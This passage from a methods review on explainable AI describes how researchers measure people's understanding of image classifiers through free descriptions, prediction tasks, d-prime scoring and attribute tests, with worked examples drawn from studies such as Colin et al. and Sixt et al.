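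Writing an explanation lowered ratings significantly only in the moderated group. Chromik and colleagues attribute this to effort, since these participants spent an average of 10.9 minutes writing, compared with 6.7 in the online group. But the groups were also recruited from different places, a university mailing list and a crowd-work site, and no comparison group repeated the ratings without doing the tasks. The drop after seeing their results is weaker evidence of an illusion, because anyone who learns they got five of eight questions wrong has good reason to lower their rating.

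Chromik and colleagues say it is uncertain whether their findings extend to images. Their participants reasoned about seven named facts, whereas a picture comes with no such list. Without one, people might be more cautious, or they might assume the classifier looks at what they would look at themselves. Either way, a researcher who wants a rating can easily make it more realistic by collecting it after participants have written their explanation, provided the participants put some effort into writing it.

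### Marking a free description

The written explanation is also evidence of what the person believes, but someone has to code it before it can be analyzed. If the researcher knows the classifier's rule, coders can check each description against it. For example, Ribeiro and colleagues had three people read each participant's reasoning about the husky classifier and decide by majority whether it mentioned the snow or the background.

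Hoffman and colleagues propose a more detailed method. They break an expert's explanation into concepts, relations and propositions. A short explanation of cruise control, for example, contains ten concepts, seven relations and six propositions, which are simple statements such as "the control unit calculates the car's speed". The coder breaks down the participant's explanation in the same way and calculates what percentage of its elements also appear in the expert's.

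They suggest that this percentage could indicate how complete the mental model is, but a participant who makes one correct statement and stops would score 100%. To measure completeness, the coder needs the percentage of the *expert's* statements that the participant mentioned. Both figures are useful, because somebody who says that the husky classifier uses "the snow, the ears and the fur" has named the feature that matters, but two of their three claims are false.

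Coders will disagree about some answers, such as whether "the scenery" counts as naming the snow. To find out how often, two coders mark the same descriptions independently and calculate Cohen's kappa, which corrects their agreement for chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) ÷ (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of descriptions on which they agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree if each handed out marks at random but as often as they actually did. In an invented example, two coders read 100 descriptions:

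| | Coder B: names the snow | Coder B: does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Coder A: names the snow** | 30 | 10 |
| **Coder A: does not** | 10 | 50 |

The two coders agree on 80 of the 100 descriptions, so *p*ₒ is 0.80. Each coder finds the snow in 40. By chance, both would find it in 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 of the descriptions and neither would find it in 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, so *p*ₑ is 0.52. Kappa is then 0.28 ÷ 0.48, or about 0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

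If each coder instead finds the snow in only 10 descriptions, and never in the same ones, they still agree on 80 of the 100 because both reject those 80, but kappa falls to −0.11. A plain percentage can therefore mislead when few participants name the right feature. A high kappa doesn't make the marks correct, though. If both coders accept "the scenery" too generously, they will agree but overstate what participants know.

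### Describing a baseball classifier

Researchers at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory collected free descriptions alongside predictions in two studies of image classifiers. In the first, Bos and colleagues (2019) had people predict a classifier's results and explain them. *Won't you see my neighbor?* (Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues, 2022) describes the follow-up and summarises the first study as finding that people did not learn to predict the classifier over several trials. The 2019 abstract gives a different account of learning, so this summary is not enough to conclude that practice doesn't help.

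People also tended to credit the classifier with aspects of their own vision. Bos and colleagues called this "effective anthropomorphism", because assuming that a machine sees as we do can be a useful first guess, though it sometimes leads to wrong predictions. This tendency resembles belief projection, but here the evidence comes from what people wrote as well as what they predicted.

The follow-up study had 149 participants, recruited through Amazon's crowd-work site. The classifier decided whether a photo was about baseball, and most of the other photos showed other sports. It combined a convolutional network, trained on ImageNet and with its last ten layers removed, with a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees. For each of 60 photos, participants gave their own label, predicted the classifier's label, rated their confidence and could write down their reasoning. They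 then saw the classifier's answer. In the second and third blocks of 20 photos, one group also saw the four photos whose network features were most similar to the test photo's.

In the first block, before the groups were treated differently, the two groups correctly predicted an average of 12.0 and 12.3 of the classifier's 20 labels. In the last block, the group that saw similar photos averaged 14.3 and the control group 12.8. This difference is statistically reliable, but the classifier was right on 14 photos in every block, so a participant who predicted the true label for every photo would have scored 14. The control group never reached that score, and the other group only slightly exceeded it.

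Participants predicted the classifier's choice better when more of the four similar photos belonged to the category it chose. They may simply have picked the most common category among the photos, which requires no idea of what the classifier looks for. The photos also affected participants' own labels, which went from 98.9% correct in the first block to 92.4% and 93.4% in the next two, while the control group stayed at about 98%. Glasgow and colleagues suggest that people had begun to "mechanomorphize" themselves, judging the photos more as the machine did.

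The comments came to nearly 100,000 words. Glasgow and colleagues drew up 46 tags for what people mentioned, such as equipment, players, venue, blurriness or an overall impression of baseball. People who saw the similar photos wrote more about the classifier, and the control group wrote more about equipment, uniforms and overall impressions. One successful participant first expected the classifier to rely on bats and gloves but later decided that the field and the uniforms mattered more, while a less successful one wrote that only "my confusion" had changed.

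These comments give a sense of how people reason, but they are weak evidence of how common each belief was. The researchers could not tag everything, so they prioritized participants who had done particularly well or badly. At least two coders tagged some of the responses, but the paper gives no kappa or other measure of agreement. Commenting was also optional on most trials. People commented on 70% of the photos that the classifier wrongly labelled as baseball and 53% of those it correctly rejected, although they wrote before they learned its answer. Odd pictures are therefore overrepresented in the comments.

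A bigger limitation is that Glasgow and colleagues report no test of which features the classifier used, so nobody can say whether the participant who settled on fields and uniforms was right. They cite the comment that a soccer ball is much larger than any ball in baseball as an example of a sophisticated mental model. The comment is sophisticated reasoning about sport, but it assumes that the classifier picks out the ball and judges its size as a person would, and the study gives no evidence of this.

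### Thinking aloud and interviews

A written comment shows what somebody concluded but usually not how they got there. In a think-aloud study, participants say what they are thinking while they work, and researchers transcribe and code the recordings. Hoffman and colleagues note that this method provides rich information about mental models but that the analysis takes a long time. Talking also takes mental effort, so Chromik and colleagues asked only six of their 40 moderated participants to think aloud.

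Those six recordings showed how wrong beliefs about the loan model formed, which a score on the eight prediction questions could not have revealed. Participants scanned the coloured table for outliers, then changed one fact at a time to see what happened. They remembered their findings as small rules. One rule, that self-employed people in rural areas were high risk, left out the effect of another fact, such as gender. Some participants assumed that increasing a value must always move the risk in the same direction, and called the model illogical when it did not.

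Researchers who want to avoid the extra effort can ask people to describe their reasoning afterwards, perhaps while they watch a recording of themselves. Interviewers can also follow up on answers. Hoffman and colleagues suggest asking people to describe the system's main steps and to imagine situations in which it might make a bad decision. The results depend heavily on the interviewer's skill, because a question like "did you notice the snow?" tells people what the husky classifier relies on.

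*Interactivity x Explainability* (Panigrahi, Jinturkar and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 24 people, with varying knowledge of birds and machine learning, about explanations for a bird classifier. In sessions of 90 to 100 minutes, each participant tried a heat map, a list of concepts and a set of example image regions. Each type of explanation had four versions. One was static, and the others let people filter out less important parts, hover over the picture to see labels, or edit the bird. In the last version, a participant could turn a red wing blue and see whether the prediction and explanation changed.

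Participants' ratings of how well they understood the model did not differ significantly between the versions, though a study of 24 people could easily miss a modest difference. In the interviews, twenty participants said editing helped them understand the model's reasoning at a high level, but twelve found it confusing, and one said it was "hard to reason about the combination of influences". The recordings support this, as participants in 61 of the 72 editing trials changed one part at a time and reversed each change before trying another. Sixteen people had misunderstood or puzzled over the static list of concepts, and six came to read it more accurately by making edits and watching the list change.

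Panigrahi and colleagues analysed the interviews by thematic analysis, in which researchers develop themes from the transcripts instead of scoring them against a known rule. Jessup, Alarcon and Harris did the same with comments from 130 people who monitored a classifier as it sorted images. In the bird study, two researchers built the codebook from four sessions and one of them coded the rest. They did not calculate agreement between coders because one person had done the coding and refined the codebook with the others. This is reasonable for identifying the kinds of difficulty people have, but it makes the counts less certain. The explanations were mock-ups, which allowed the researchers to control what participants saw. The study can therefore show how people read and use such explanations, but not whether they came to understand a working classifier.

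### What people can put into words

The main argument for verbal reports is that they show what a person wrongly believes. If someone predicts the husky classifier's outputs badly, the score shows that their mental model is wrong, but not whether they think the classifier goes by ears, fur or size. A developer who wants to improve the explanation needs to know which. Descriptions can also distinguish beliefs that lead to the same predictions, such as "it responds to snow" and "it responds to anything pale".

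But people may know less than their descriptions suggest. A participant who has to give a reason can make one up, and may state it as confidently as a belief they actually used. Asking can also change the belief, because explaining something to oneself helps one learn it, as Hoffman and colleagues point out. If participants describe the classifier halfway through an experiment, they may do better in the second half for that reason alone. The researcher can ask at the end instead, or include a group that never has to explain.

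People may also know more than they can say. Hoffman and colleagues cite a 1984 study by Berry and Broadbent in which people could control a simulated industrial process well even though their understanding of it was limited or incorrect. With AI classifiers, Baer and colleagues found that people who predicted accurately often named the wrong rule. In such cases, a researcher who relied on people's descriptions would miss what they had learned about how the system behaves.

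Hoffman and colleagues still think people can describe their understanding if the researcher gives them enough structure, such as guiding questions. They recommend using more than one method, since a good result on one task may not carry over to another. To limit the work, they suggest eliciting mental models from only 10 to 12 participants. If the quality of those models correlates with performance, later studies could measure performance alone. This saves a lot of transcription, but the sample is too small to test the correlation reliably. With 12 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.58 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, so a researcher could easily miss a moderate relationship or badly misjudge its strength.

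## Asking people to predict the classifier's output

Forward simulation tests whether people can use what they believe about a classifier, by comparing their predictions with its labels. Someone who has learned to say "it goes by the snow" may still be unable to use that to predict the label for a new photo.

Scoring the predictions is simple, but a high score can come from the explanation, practice, closer attention or a favourable choice of pictures. Most of the work in designing such an experiment goes into separating these causes.

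### Running the experiment

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) tested saliency maps with 1,150 people recruited through Amazon's crowd-work site. One of its three tasks used photos of huskies and wolves, and the same network that Ribeiro and colleagues had used. The network again relied on the background.

The photos were chosen so that the classifier was right about half of them and wrong about the other half. Anyone who predicted that the classifier would give the same labels they would give themselves would therefore score 50%, no better than guessing.

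Each participant went through three rounds. In the training phase, they saw five photos with the classifier's labels, and most groups also saw a map for each photo. In the test phase, they predicted the classifier's labels for seven new photos, without maps. The five training photos stayed on the screen so that nobody had to rely on memory. Participants never saw the true labels, because Colin and colleagues thought showing them would serve no purpose and might bias participants.

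Other researchers also have people predict during training. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), which used plots of measurements over time instead of photos, participants predicted the AI's classification and then saw it.

Participants earned $1.40 for a task of five to eight minutes, so they had a reason to rush. Colin and colleagues excluded anyone who failed a practice session, answered a question about the instructions wrongly, or missed a "catch trial", a test photo that was also among the training photos still on the screen. This left 723 people. The screening reduces the concern about careless answers, but it also means the results apply only to people who were paying attention.

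### Controls

People can learn from the classifier's labels without any explanation. In the husky task, the group that saw no maps went from 55.7% correct in the first round to 66.2% in the second. A researcher who tested only people with maps might have credited the maps with a similar improvement. The output-only baseline prevents this mistake by giving one group the same pictures and labels without the explanation.

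A map might also help simply because it makes people look longer. To test this, Colin and colleagues gave another group placebo maps, which came from a model of human vision and marked whatever stood out in a picture, without using the classifier. But a placebo can mislead people who take its irrelevant marks seriously. Real maps could therefore beat the placebo and still be no better than showing no map, so an experiment needs both comparisons.

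Another choice is whether to test separate groups or the same people before and after they see explanations. Before-and-after testing needs fewer people because each person is compared with themselves, but practice may also improve their predictions. Colin and colleagues criticise an earlier experiment by Hase and Bansal for this reason, since its participants always worked without explanations first. Reversing the order for half the participants only partly solves this, because people can't forget an explanation they have already seen.

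Separate groups avoid the problem if the researcher assigns people at random and keeps them in their assigned groups. In *Alterfactual Explanations*, Mertes, Karle and colleagues (2022) assigned 113 people to three groups with explanations and one without, but then moved everyone who had never opened an explanation into the group without explanations. Their analysis of satisfaction across the three explanation groups implies that only 45 people remained in them. If less motivated people tend to skip explanations, moving them makes the explanations look more helpful than they are.

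The last choice is whether to show people explanations during the test. Colin and colleagues hid them because an explanation can give away the answer. For example, a method could colour the whole map red whenever the label is "wolf" and blue whenever it is "husky". People would soon predict every label correctly without learning that the classifier relies on snow.

Real explanations can give away the classifier's output in less obvious ways. Mertes and colleagues' 2022 study used an imaginary AI that judged whether historical documents were forged, and it classified any document of 50 words or fewer as a forgery. Participants saw counterfactual explanations while they made their predictions. For a forged document of 40 words, the explanation showed a version with 51. Someone who noticed that the explanations added words only to forgeries could predict correctly without knowing the word limit.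 The groups' predictions did not differ significantly in accuracy, but their knowledge of which features mattered did.

A test that hides explanations measures only what people have learned from earlier pictures. A doctor who will always have an explanation map next to the scan may want to know whether it helps with that scan. To study this, a researcher has to show explanations during the test, and could check whether these give away the classifier's output by asking another group to predict it from the explanations alone.

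### Percent correct and d-prime

A percentage can also hide a habit of giving one answer. Suppose the classifier labels 80 of 100 test photos "wolf" and 20 "husky". Two invented participants, Ana and Ben, predict all 100:

| | Predicted "wolf" when the label was "wolf" | Predicted "wolf" when the label was "husky" | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 72 of 80 | 18 of 20 | 74 |
| Ben | 60 of 80 | 6 of 20 | 74 |

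Ana answers "wolf" 90% of the time regardless of which label the classifier gives, so her predictions carry no information about that label. Ben's predictions do carry information about it, but he and Ana both have a fidelity of 74%.

Psychologists separate the two with a measure from signal detection theory called *d-prime*:

*d*′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

Here a hit is predicting "wolf" when the classifier's label is "wolf", and a false alarm is predicting "wolf" when its label is "husky". The function *z* converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so *z*(0.50) is 0. Ana's hit rate and false-alarm rate are both 0.90, which gives a *d*′ of 0. For Ben:

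*d*′ = *z*(0.75) − *z*(0.30) = 0.67 − (−0.52) ≈ 1.20

The measure needs a fair number of pictures. If someone makes no false alarms, *z* is infinite, and this would happen often with only seven test photos. Researchers then have to adjust the extreme rates slightly or pool several people's answers.

Fidelity and *d*′ both treat every wrong prediction as equally wrong. Hamid, Dodge and colleagues avoided this in *Loss in Value*, a study of 69 people who predicted an AI's moves in an extended version of tic-tac-toe. They scored each prediction by subtracting the value the AI gave the predicted move from the value it gave its own move. This graded score showed a visible difference between two versions of the explanations on six of 17 predictions, compared with one for right-or-wrong scoring.

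The same idea would work for a classifier that outputs probabilities. If it gives "wolf" 0.52 and "husky" 0.46, a participant who predicts "husky" loses 0.06. If the probabilities are 0.98 and 0.01, the same prediction loses 0.97.

### Huskies, leaves and foxes

Colin and colleagues tested six saliency methods. With the baseline and the placebo, there were eight groups of about 30 people for each task. Grad-CAM and plain gradients appeared earlier in this report. SmoothGrad averages the gradients over many noisy copies of the picture. Integrated Gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a blank picture to the real one, and a simpler method multiplies each pixel's gradient by its value. Occlusion slides a patch over the picture and records how the output changes.

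To compare the methods, they divided each group's accuracy by the baseline group's accuracy after the same number of training pictures, *K*:

Utility-*K* = accuracy after training with explanations ÷ accuracy after training without them

In the third round of the husky task, people who had seen Grad-CAM maps predicted 84.1% of the labels correctly, compared with 62.9% in the baseline group:

84.1 ÷ 62.9 ≈ 1.34

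The ratios for the first two rounds were 1.39 and 1.29. Colin and colleagues define the overall Utility score as the area under the curve of these ratios. The published scores match the plain average of the ratios, which is also 1.34 here. Scores in bold were significantly better than the baseline.

| Shown during training | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only (baseline) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
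| Placebo maps | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Plain gradients | 1.06 | **1.13** | 1.00 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | **1.11** | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | **1.20** | **1.13** | 0.93 |
| Grad-CAM | **1.34** | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | **1.22** | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Gradient × input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |

The leaves came from two plant families that people cannot tell apart by shape, and the network seemed to rely on the veins or the edges. Colin and colleagues didn't balance right and wrong labels here because they didn't expect crowd workers to know any botany. The baseline group still reached 78.6% by the third round, which left less room for the maps to help.

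SmoothGrad was the only method that helped significantly in both tasks. Plain gradients tied for last among the six methods on huskies and tied for first on leaves. Colin and colleagues suggest that how well a method works depends on the size of the feature. Grad-CAM and Occlusion produce coarse blobs, which are good enough to show that a classifier uses the background but too blurred to pick out a vein. This explanation is plausible, though they proposed it after seeing the results.

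The fox photos came from ImageNet. ResNet-50 often confuses kit foxes with red foxes, so the researchers could again choose a set of photos, half of which it mislabelled. No method beat the baseline, and an overall test found no significant difference among the eight groups. With 30 people per group, the experiment could have missed a small benefit, but the best score was 1.00, so there is no sign of one in the data.

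Colin and colleagues then tested one possible explanation, that the maps for the foxes were less faithful, by computing a deletion score for each method on each dataset. The scores for the foxes were not clearly different from those for the other datasets. Across methods, faithfulness had a weak and, if anything, negative relationship with Utility. The methods that helped people least with huskies and leaves had some of the best deletion scores. Insertion and a third faithfulness score predicted Utility no better.

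This means that a developer who chooses the map with the best deletion score may not get the one that helps users most. But the comparison included only six methods, and a deletion score depends heavily on what fills the deleted area, so we can't conclude that faithful maps are bad for people.

Map complexity, measured by the size of the compressed map, did not explain the failure either. Simpler maps went with higher Utility on huskies, but the results for leaves were unclear, and the fox maps were no more complex than the others.

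They favour a different explanation, which is that a saliency map shows *where* the evidence is but not *what* it is, as with the red sports car. This should confuse people most when the marked regions look alike in both categories. On a computed scale of visual similarity, the marked regions scored 0.38 to 0.41 for the foxes and 0.24 to 0.31 for the huskies and wolves. The leaves fit this explanation less well, because Integrated Gradients scored 0.41 there, as high as any method on the foxes, and still helped people significantly.

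### Predicting the classifier's mistakes

Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested 64 people with technical backgrounds on VGG16, an older convolutional network. Participants predicted whether the network would detect a cat in seven photos and a horse in seven others. For each photo, they could study 12 similar training photos with the network's results. Half the participants also saw saliency maps for these examples, and half saw the network's numerical scores, with or without the maps, making four groups. Nobody saw a map for the photo they were judging, so the maps could not reveal the answer.

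People predicted 60.7% of the results correctly with maps and 55.1% without them. The difference is barely significant (p = 0.045) and amounts to less than one extra correct prediction per 14 photos. The numerical scores did not significantly affect accuracy, and neither maps nor scores changed people's confidence.

The network was right about only six of the 14 photos, but participants expected it to be right 67.3% of the time. They predicted 79.4% of its correct detections, 46.9% of its false detections and 36.7% of the animals it missed. Belief projection would produce this pattern, though participants probably didn't all project every time. Someone who did would have predicted all six correct detections and none of the mistakes, or 42.9% of the results overall. The researchers warn against reading much into the comparison between types of result, because they did not fully vary the order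 of the photos and included none in which the network correctly found no animal.

Participants also listed features they thought the network was sensitive to, and the maps had a larger effect on these lists. Among participants who saw maps, 83.9% of the listed features were things a map can highlight, such as legs or outlines, compared with 54.6% among those who saw none. Those who saw no maps more often mentioned the background, colour and other general properties. So the maps changed people's beliefs about the network but did not make their predictions much better. Someone can know that legs matter without knowing what the network will do when grass hides them. The maps may also have drawn attention away from brightness or contrast, which can affect the output but have no specific location to highlight.

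Projection fails on the classifier's mistakes, so it makes sense to report accuracy on them separately. Rong, Qian and colleagues (2023) did this in *I-CEE*, a study of 100 people who learned about a bird classifier and a traffic-sign classifier from 20 example explanations. One group saw examples that an algorithm had chosen for a particular type of learner, and the other saw examples chosen by Yang and colleagues' method. On traffic signs, the tailored examples raised accuracy by 11.5 percentage points. On birds, overall accuracy was similar, but on the six of 15 test photos that the classifier had mislabelled, the tailored group got 46.3% right and the other group 40.3%. Both groups saw explanations, so the study does not show whether either way of choosing examples is better than labels alone.

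### Learning from practice alone

*Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* (Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues, 2018) shows how much people can learn about a visual question answering model without explanations. The model receives a picture and a question and chooses one of 1,000 answers. It had some odd tendencies. For example, when asked for the colour of a small object, it might give the main colour of the whole picture, even if the object wasn't there.

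Each of 280 crowd workers saw 100 pictures with one question, such as "Is it raining?", and trained on the first 50. Some predicted whether the model would answer correctly. Others predicted its exact answer, which is forward simulation in the strict sense. Some workers got feedback after each training picture. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions in the test phase and the percentage a simple rule would have gotten right.

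| | Will it be correct? | What will it answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Simple rule | 58.3 (always expect a correct answer) | 31.4 (always give the model's most common answer to that question) |
| People without feedback | 62.7 | 21.3 |
| People with feedback | 75.8 | 51.1 |

Fifty examples more than doubled people's accuracy at predicting the exact answer. People also did much better than the simple rule, so they had learned more than which answer was most common. Practice helped less in Glasgow and colleagues' baseball study, where the control group improved by less than one photo in 20.

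The researchers also tried three explanations: a bar chart of the model's confidence in its top five answers, a map of its internal attention, and Grad-CAM. None made a significant difference, whether people saw it with feedback throughout, with feedback during training only, or at test without any feedback. With 280 people spread over so many conditions, the study could have missed a modest benefit.

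The maps did contain useful information. A small neural network predicted the model's failures with 73.1% accuracy from the question and the Grad-CAM map, compared with 65% from the question and ordinary image features. The network had far more training examples than any participant, so comparing its accuracy with theirs would be unfair, but the result suggests that people had trouble using the information in the maps. When the researchers tried the task themselves, they found it easy to see patterns in the explanations that weren't there.

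### Studies from 2025 and 2026

*VisionLogic* (Geng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) used Colin and colleagues' procedure to test concept-based explanations with 465 participants. Its method searches for image regions that support a network's internal features and checks each region by blurring it. The method had higher Utility scores than two older concept methods, ACE and CRAFT, on three pairs of animals. The difference was significant for the husky/wolf and otter/beaver pairs.

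The baseline group's high accuracy makes these results harder to interpret. On otters and beavers, people who saw only labels reached 92.2% in the third round, so even perfect predictions would have given a ratio of only 1.08. ACE scored 0.96 on this pair, so a method could beat ACE without beating the baseline. On kit foxes and red foxes, the baseline group correctly predicted 84% to 89% of the labels, compared with about 60% for the baseline group in Colin and colleagues' experiment on the same species. This is probably because the classifier made fewer mistakes on the new test photos, in which case people could score well by naming the animal.

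Researchers sometimes use the idea of simulation loosely. *Keeping Parts Honest* (Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams, 2026) describes a vision transformer that divides the bird in an image into parts, processes each part or pair of parts separately, and adds up their evidence. Its explanation lists exactly how much each part or pair contributed. The researchers note that fewer than 1% of papers on explainable AI test their explanations with people, and they ran a pilot study with 33 people.

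Participants saw a photo with four explanations, each for a different possible species, and picked one. Their pick matched the model's prediction on 51.5% of trials with the new model, 46.5% with an earlier part-based model called ProtoViT, 38.4% with Grad-CAM and 33.3% with another part-based model, PDiscoFormer. The researchers conclude that faithful explanations seem to make a model's decisions easier to anticipate.

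But the instructions asked people to pick the *true* species and warned them that the model could be wrong, so the picks measure *h*, the person's own label, and not *g*, the label they expect from the model. A participant who rightly suspected a mistake and picked the true species would have lost a point. The explanations were also visible during the test, and no group took it without them. Each method had 99 trials, so the lead over ProtoViT is only five picks. The significance tests compare how often people picked the true species, and on that measure the new model clearly beat only PDiscoFormer.

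In another task, the same people saw one explanation, without the model's label, and judged whether the model was right. To calculate *d*′ for this task, a hit is accepting a correct prediction and a false alarm is accepting a wrong one. With PDiscoFormer, people accepted 77.6% of the correct predictions and 76.0% of the wrong ones, a *d*′ of about 0.05, which means they could hardly tell the two apart. The published rates give a *d*′ of about 0.18 for the new model and 0.76 for Grad-CAM. The method that came first on the matching score therefore did poorly here. The sample is too small to settle which method is better, and the researchers say a larger study is under way.

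### Right predictions from a wrong theory

Even in a well-controlled experiment, a participant can score highly while being wrong about how the classifier decides. Suppose a classifier outputs "wolf" whenever there is snow and "husky" otherwise, and a test has 20 photos: eight wolves on snow, eight huskies on grass, two wolves on grass and two huskies on snow. A participant who thinks the classifier looks at the animal will get the first 16 right and the last four wrong, scoring 80%.

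*d*′ does not reveal the mistake. The participant predicts "wolf" for eight of the ten photos that the classifier labels "wolf" and for two of the ten that it labels "husky", which gives a respectable *d*′ of 1.68. Adding more photos in the same proportions wouldn't reveal it.

What helps is to choose photos on which the rival theories disagree. Before the experiment, the researcher lists the theories that people might hold, perhaps from written descriptions in a pilot study, and works out what each one predicts:

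| Photo | "It goes by the animal" | "It goes by snow" | "It goes by pale ground" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf on snow | wolf | wolf | wolf |
| Husky on grass | husky | husky | husky |
| Husky on snow | husky | wolf | wolf |
| Wolf on grass | wolf | husky | husky |
| Husky on white sand | husky | husky | wolf |

Photos like the first two can't distinguish between these theories, no matter how many the test includes. The next two distinguish theories based on the animal from theories based on the background, and the last distinguishes a theory based on snow from one based on pale ground. The researcher still has to run the classifier on the photo of the husky on sand, because the correct answer is whatever label the classifier gives.

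If half of the 20 photos reverse the usual pairing, the participant who believes the network goes by the animal drops to 50%. Someone who guesses would also average 50%, so the researcher should report scores for ordinary and reversed photos separately. The participant who believes this gets all ten ordinary photos right and all ten reversed ones wrong, while the guesser gets about half of each right. The test should include both kinds, since anyone who thought the network always got the animal wrong would score 100% on reversed photos alone. Ten reversed photos are also better than four, because a guesser has a 1 in 16 chance of getting all four right but only a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten right.

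Colin and colleagues balanced right and wrong labels so that people could not score well by assuming that the classifier goes by the true category. In the husky task, this balance also separates the animal from the background, because the classifier goes wrong when the two disagree. For the foxes, nobody had established which features the network used, and the balance could not show whether people were thinking of the fox's ears or its fur.

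The choice of training photos matters too. If they show only wolves on snow and huskies on grass, the labels fit both theories, and the output-only group can't tell which is right. If the group with maps then does better on the reversed photos, the maps are the likely reason. But if the training photos include reversed cases, an attentive person can work out the classifier's strategy from the labels alone.

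Researchers can make test images from parts of a photo instead of looking for suitable new photos. In *One Explanation is Not Enough* (2020), people predicted how a classifier would respond to a new selection of patches from a photo they had studied. Such a test could distinguish someone who thinks the classifier needs to see a bird's head from someone who thinks the wing and tail are enough.

Software can also produce the pictures. Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2024), in *Relevant Irrelevance*, trained a generator to change a picture as much as possible without affecting a classifier's decision. For a network that told ankle boots from sneakers, the generator changed features such as the shoe's colour. They found that these pictures, used as explanations, helped people understand individual decisions better than counterfactual pictures did. About 12% of the counterfactual pictures failed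 to change the label as intended, which may have put them at a disadvantage. The generator's pictures could also serve as test items, since a participant who thinks colour matters would expect a different label for the recoloured boot.

Diagnostic photos are unusual by design, so a score on them does not estimate how well people would predict the classifier in everyday use. Wolves on grass may make up half of the test photos but only one in a hundred photos in a wildlife archive. To measure everyday prediction as well, a researcher needs to add a random sample of photos from that everyday use and score it separately.

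## Testing whether people know which features matter

People with a wrong theory of how a classifier decides can still predict its labels well, so researchers also test the theory more directly. They can ask people which attributes of a picture the classifier uses, or whether a specific change to the picture would change the label.

### Asking which attributes the classifier uses

In an attribute test, participants study pictures with the classifier's outputs, with or without an explanation. They then mark each attribute on a list as relevant or irrelevant. For the husky classifier, the list might include the ground, the fur, the ears and the pose. The correct answers come from experiments on the classifier.

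The simplest score is the percentage of attributes that a person marks correctly. But if three of five attributes are relevant, someone who marks all five as relevant scores 60%. As with predictions, reporting hits (relevant attributes marked relevant) and false alarms (irrelevant attributes marked relevant) is more informative.

This test catches a mistake that forward simulation can miss. Someone who thinks the husky classifier relies on the animal may predict its outputs well, but they will mark the ears as relevant and the ground as irrelevant. A weakness of this test, compared with forward simulation, is that the list gives hints. Someone who would never have thought of the ground may start looking at it once they see it on the list.

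### Asking what a change would do

An attribute test also doesn't measure whether people know how the classifier combines features. Suppose a classifier returns "wolf" if a photo has either snow or a pale sky. Someone who marks both as relevant gets full marks, even if they wrongly think that replacing the snow with grass would change the label of a photo with a pale sky. The label would stay the same because the sky is enough on its own. Counterfactual simulation can reveal this error.

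The score is the share of edits where the participant's answer matches what the classifier does. If most edits leave the label unchanged, a participant who always answers "no change" will score well, so it makes sense to report accuracy separately for edits that change the label and edits that don't.

A participant can predict the new output instead of answering yes or no. *Improving Users' Mental Model with Attention-directed Counterfactual Edits* (2021) describes such a test for a visual question answering model. Each participant saw 20 pictures, each with a question and the model's answer. Some also saw the model's answers for two edited versions of each picture. For each picture, participants then predicted the model's answer to the same question about a test picture.

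In *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022), people made the edits themselves. They saw a handwritten digit that a convolutional network had misread, such as a 5, and changed the image to help the network label it correctly. One group had to make the smallest changes possible. A successful edit is much harder to produce by luck than a correct yes-or-no answer. But someone who draws a clearer 5 may succeed without knowing anything about the network. The instruction to change as little as possible reduces this problem, because it pushes people to decide which strokes matter.

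### Peeky and Stretchy

In *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) used an attribute test to find out whether explanations help people more than pictures and outputs alone. They wrote a program that draws two imaginary animals, Peeky and Stretchy, so that no participant would already know about them. Each animal has four spine blocks and four leg blocks. One pair of legs always sticks out, while the other pair sits further inwards on a Peeky and further outwards on a Stretchy. The program also controls the animal's colour, block shape and posture, and the background colour.

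The researchers tied two of these attributes to the type of animal. Leg position ranged from 0 to 1, and an animal between 0.48 and 0.52 was equally likely to be either type. In this range, Stretchies tended to be red and Peekies blue, so colour helped the network classify animals with ambiguous legs. The link with colour faded as the legs became clearer. Block shape followed the opposite pattern. Obvious Peekies had mostly cubic blocks and obvious Stretchies mostly round ones, but shape carried no information when the legs were ambiguous. Background and posture were unrelated to the type of animal.

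They then trained a network, which labelled 96.7% of test images correctly, and measured how much it relied on each attribute:

| Attribute changed | Labels that flipped (%) | *R*² | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | 41.7 | 0.93 | relevant |
| Animal colour | 7.1 | 0.75 | relevant |
| Block shape | 3.9 | 0.31 | relevant |
| Background colour | 2.6 | 0.01 | irrelevant |
| Posture (bending) | 3.6 | 0.00 | irrelevant |

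Bending the animal flipped nearly as many labels as changing the shape of its blocks. The two attributes differ in *R*², the share of the variation in the network's output explained by a straight-line relationship with the attribute. Changing block shape pushed the output in a fairly consistent direction, while bending pushed it either way at random. Calling posture irrelevant on these grounds is reasonable, but a participant who noticed that bending sometimes changes the label would still lose a point.

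The main study had 240 participants from the crowd-work site Prolific, all with academic degrees. They watched three tutorial videos, passed comprehension tests and earned a bonus for each correct answer. Sixt and colleagues assigned 80 people to each of three conditions, all of which showed the same number of images:

- *Output-only baseline.* A grid of 50 images, sorted into five columns by the network's output, from "very certain" that it was a Peeky, through "unsure", to "very certain" that it was a Stretchy.
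- *Counterfactuals.* A grid in which each row showed one animal changing gradually until the network's output moved from one label to the other.
- *Concepts.* Rows of example images with highlighted regions, where each row stood for a pattern that an algorithm had found in the network's internal activity.

The counterfactuals were possible because the network was invertible, meaning that it could turn a picture *x* into a list of internal features *z* and also turn the features back into a picture. Its output was a weighted sum of these features:

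output = *w* · *z* + *b*

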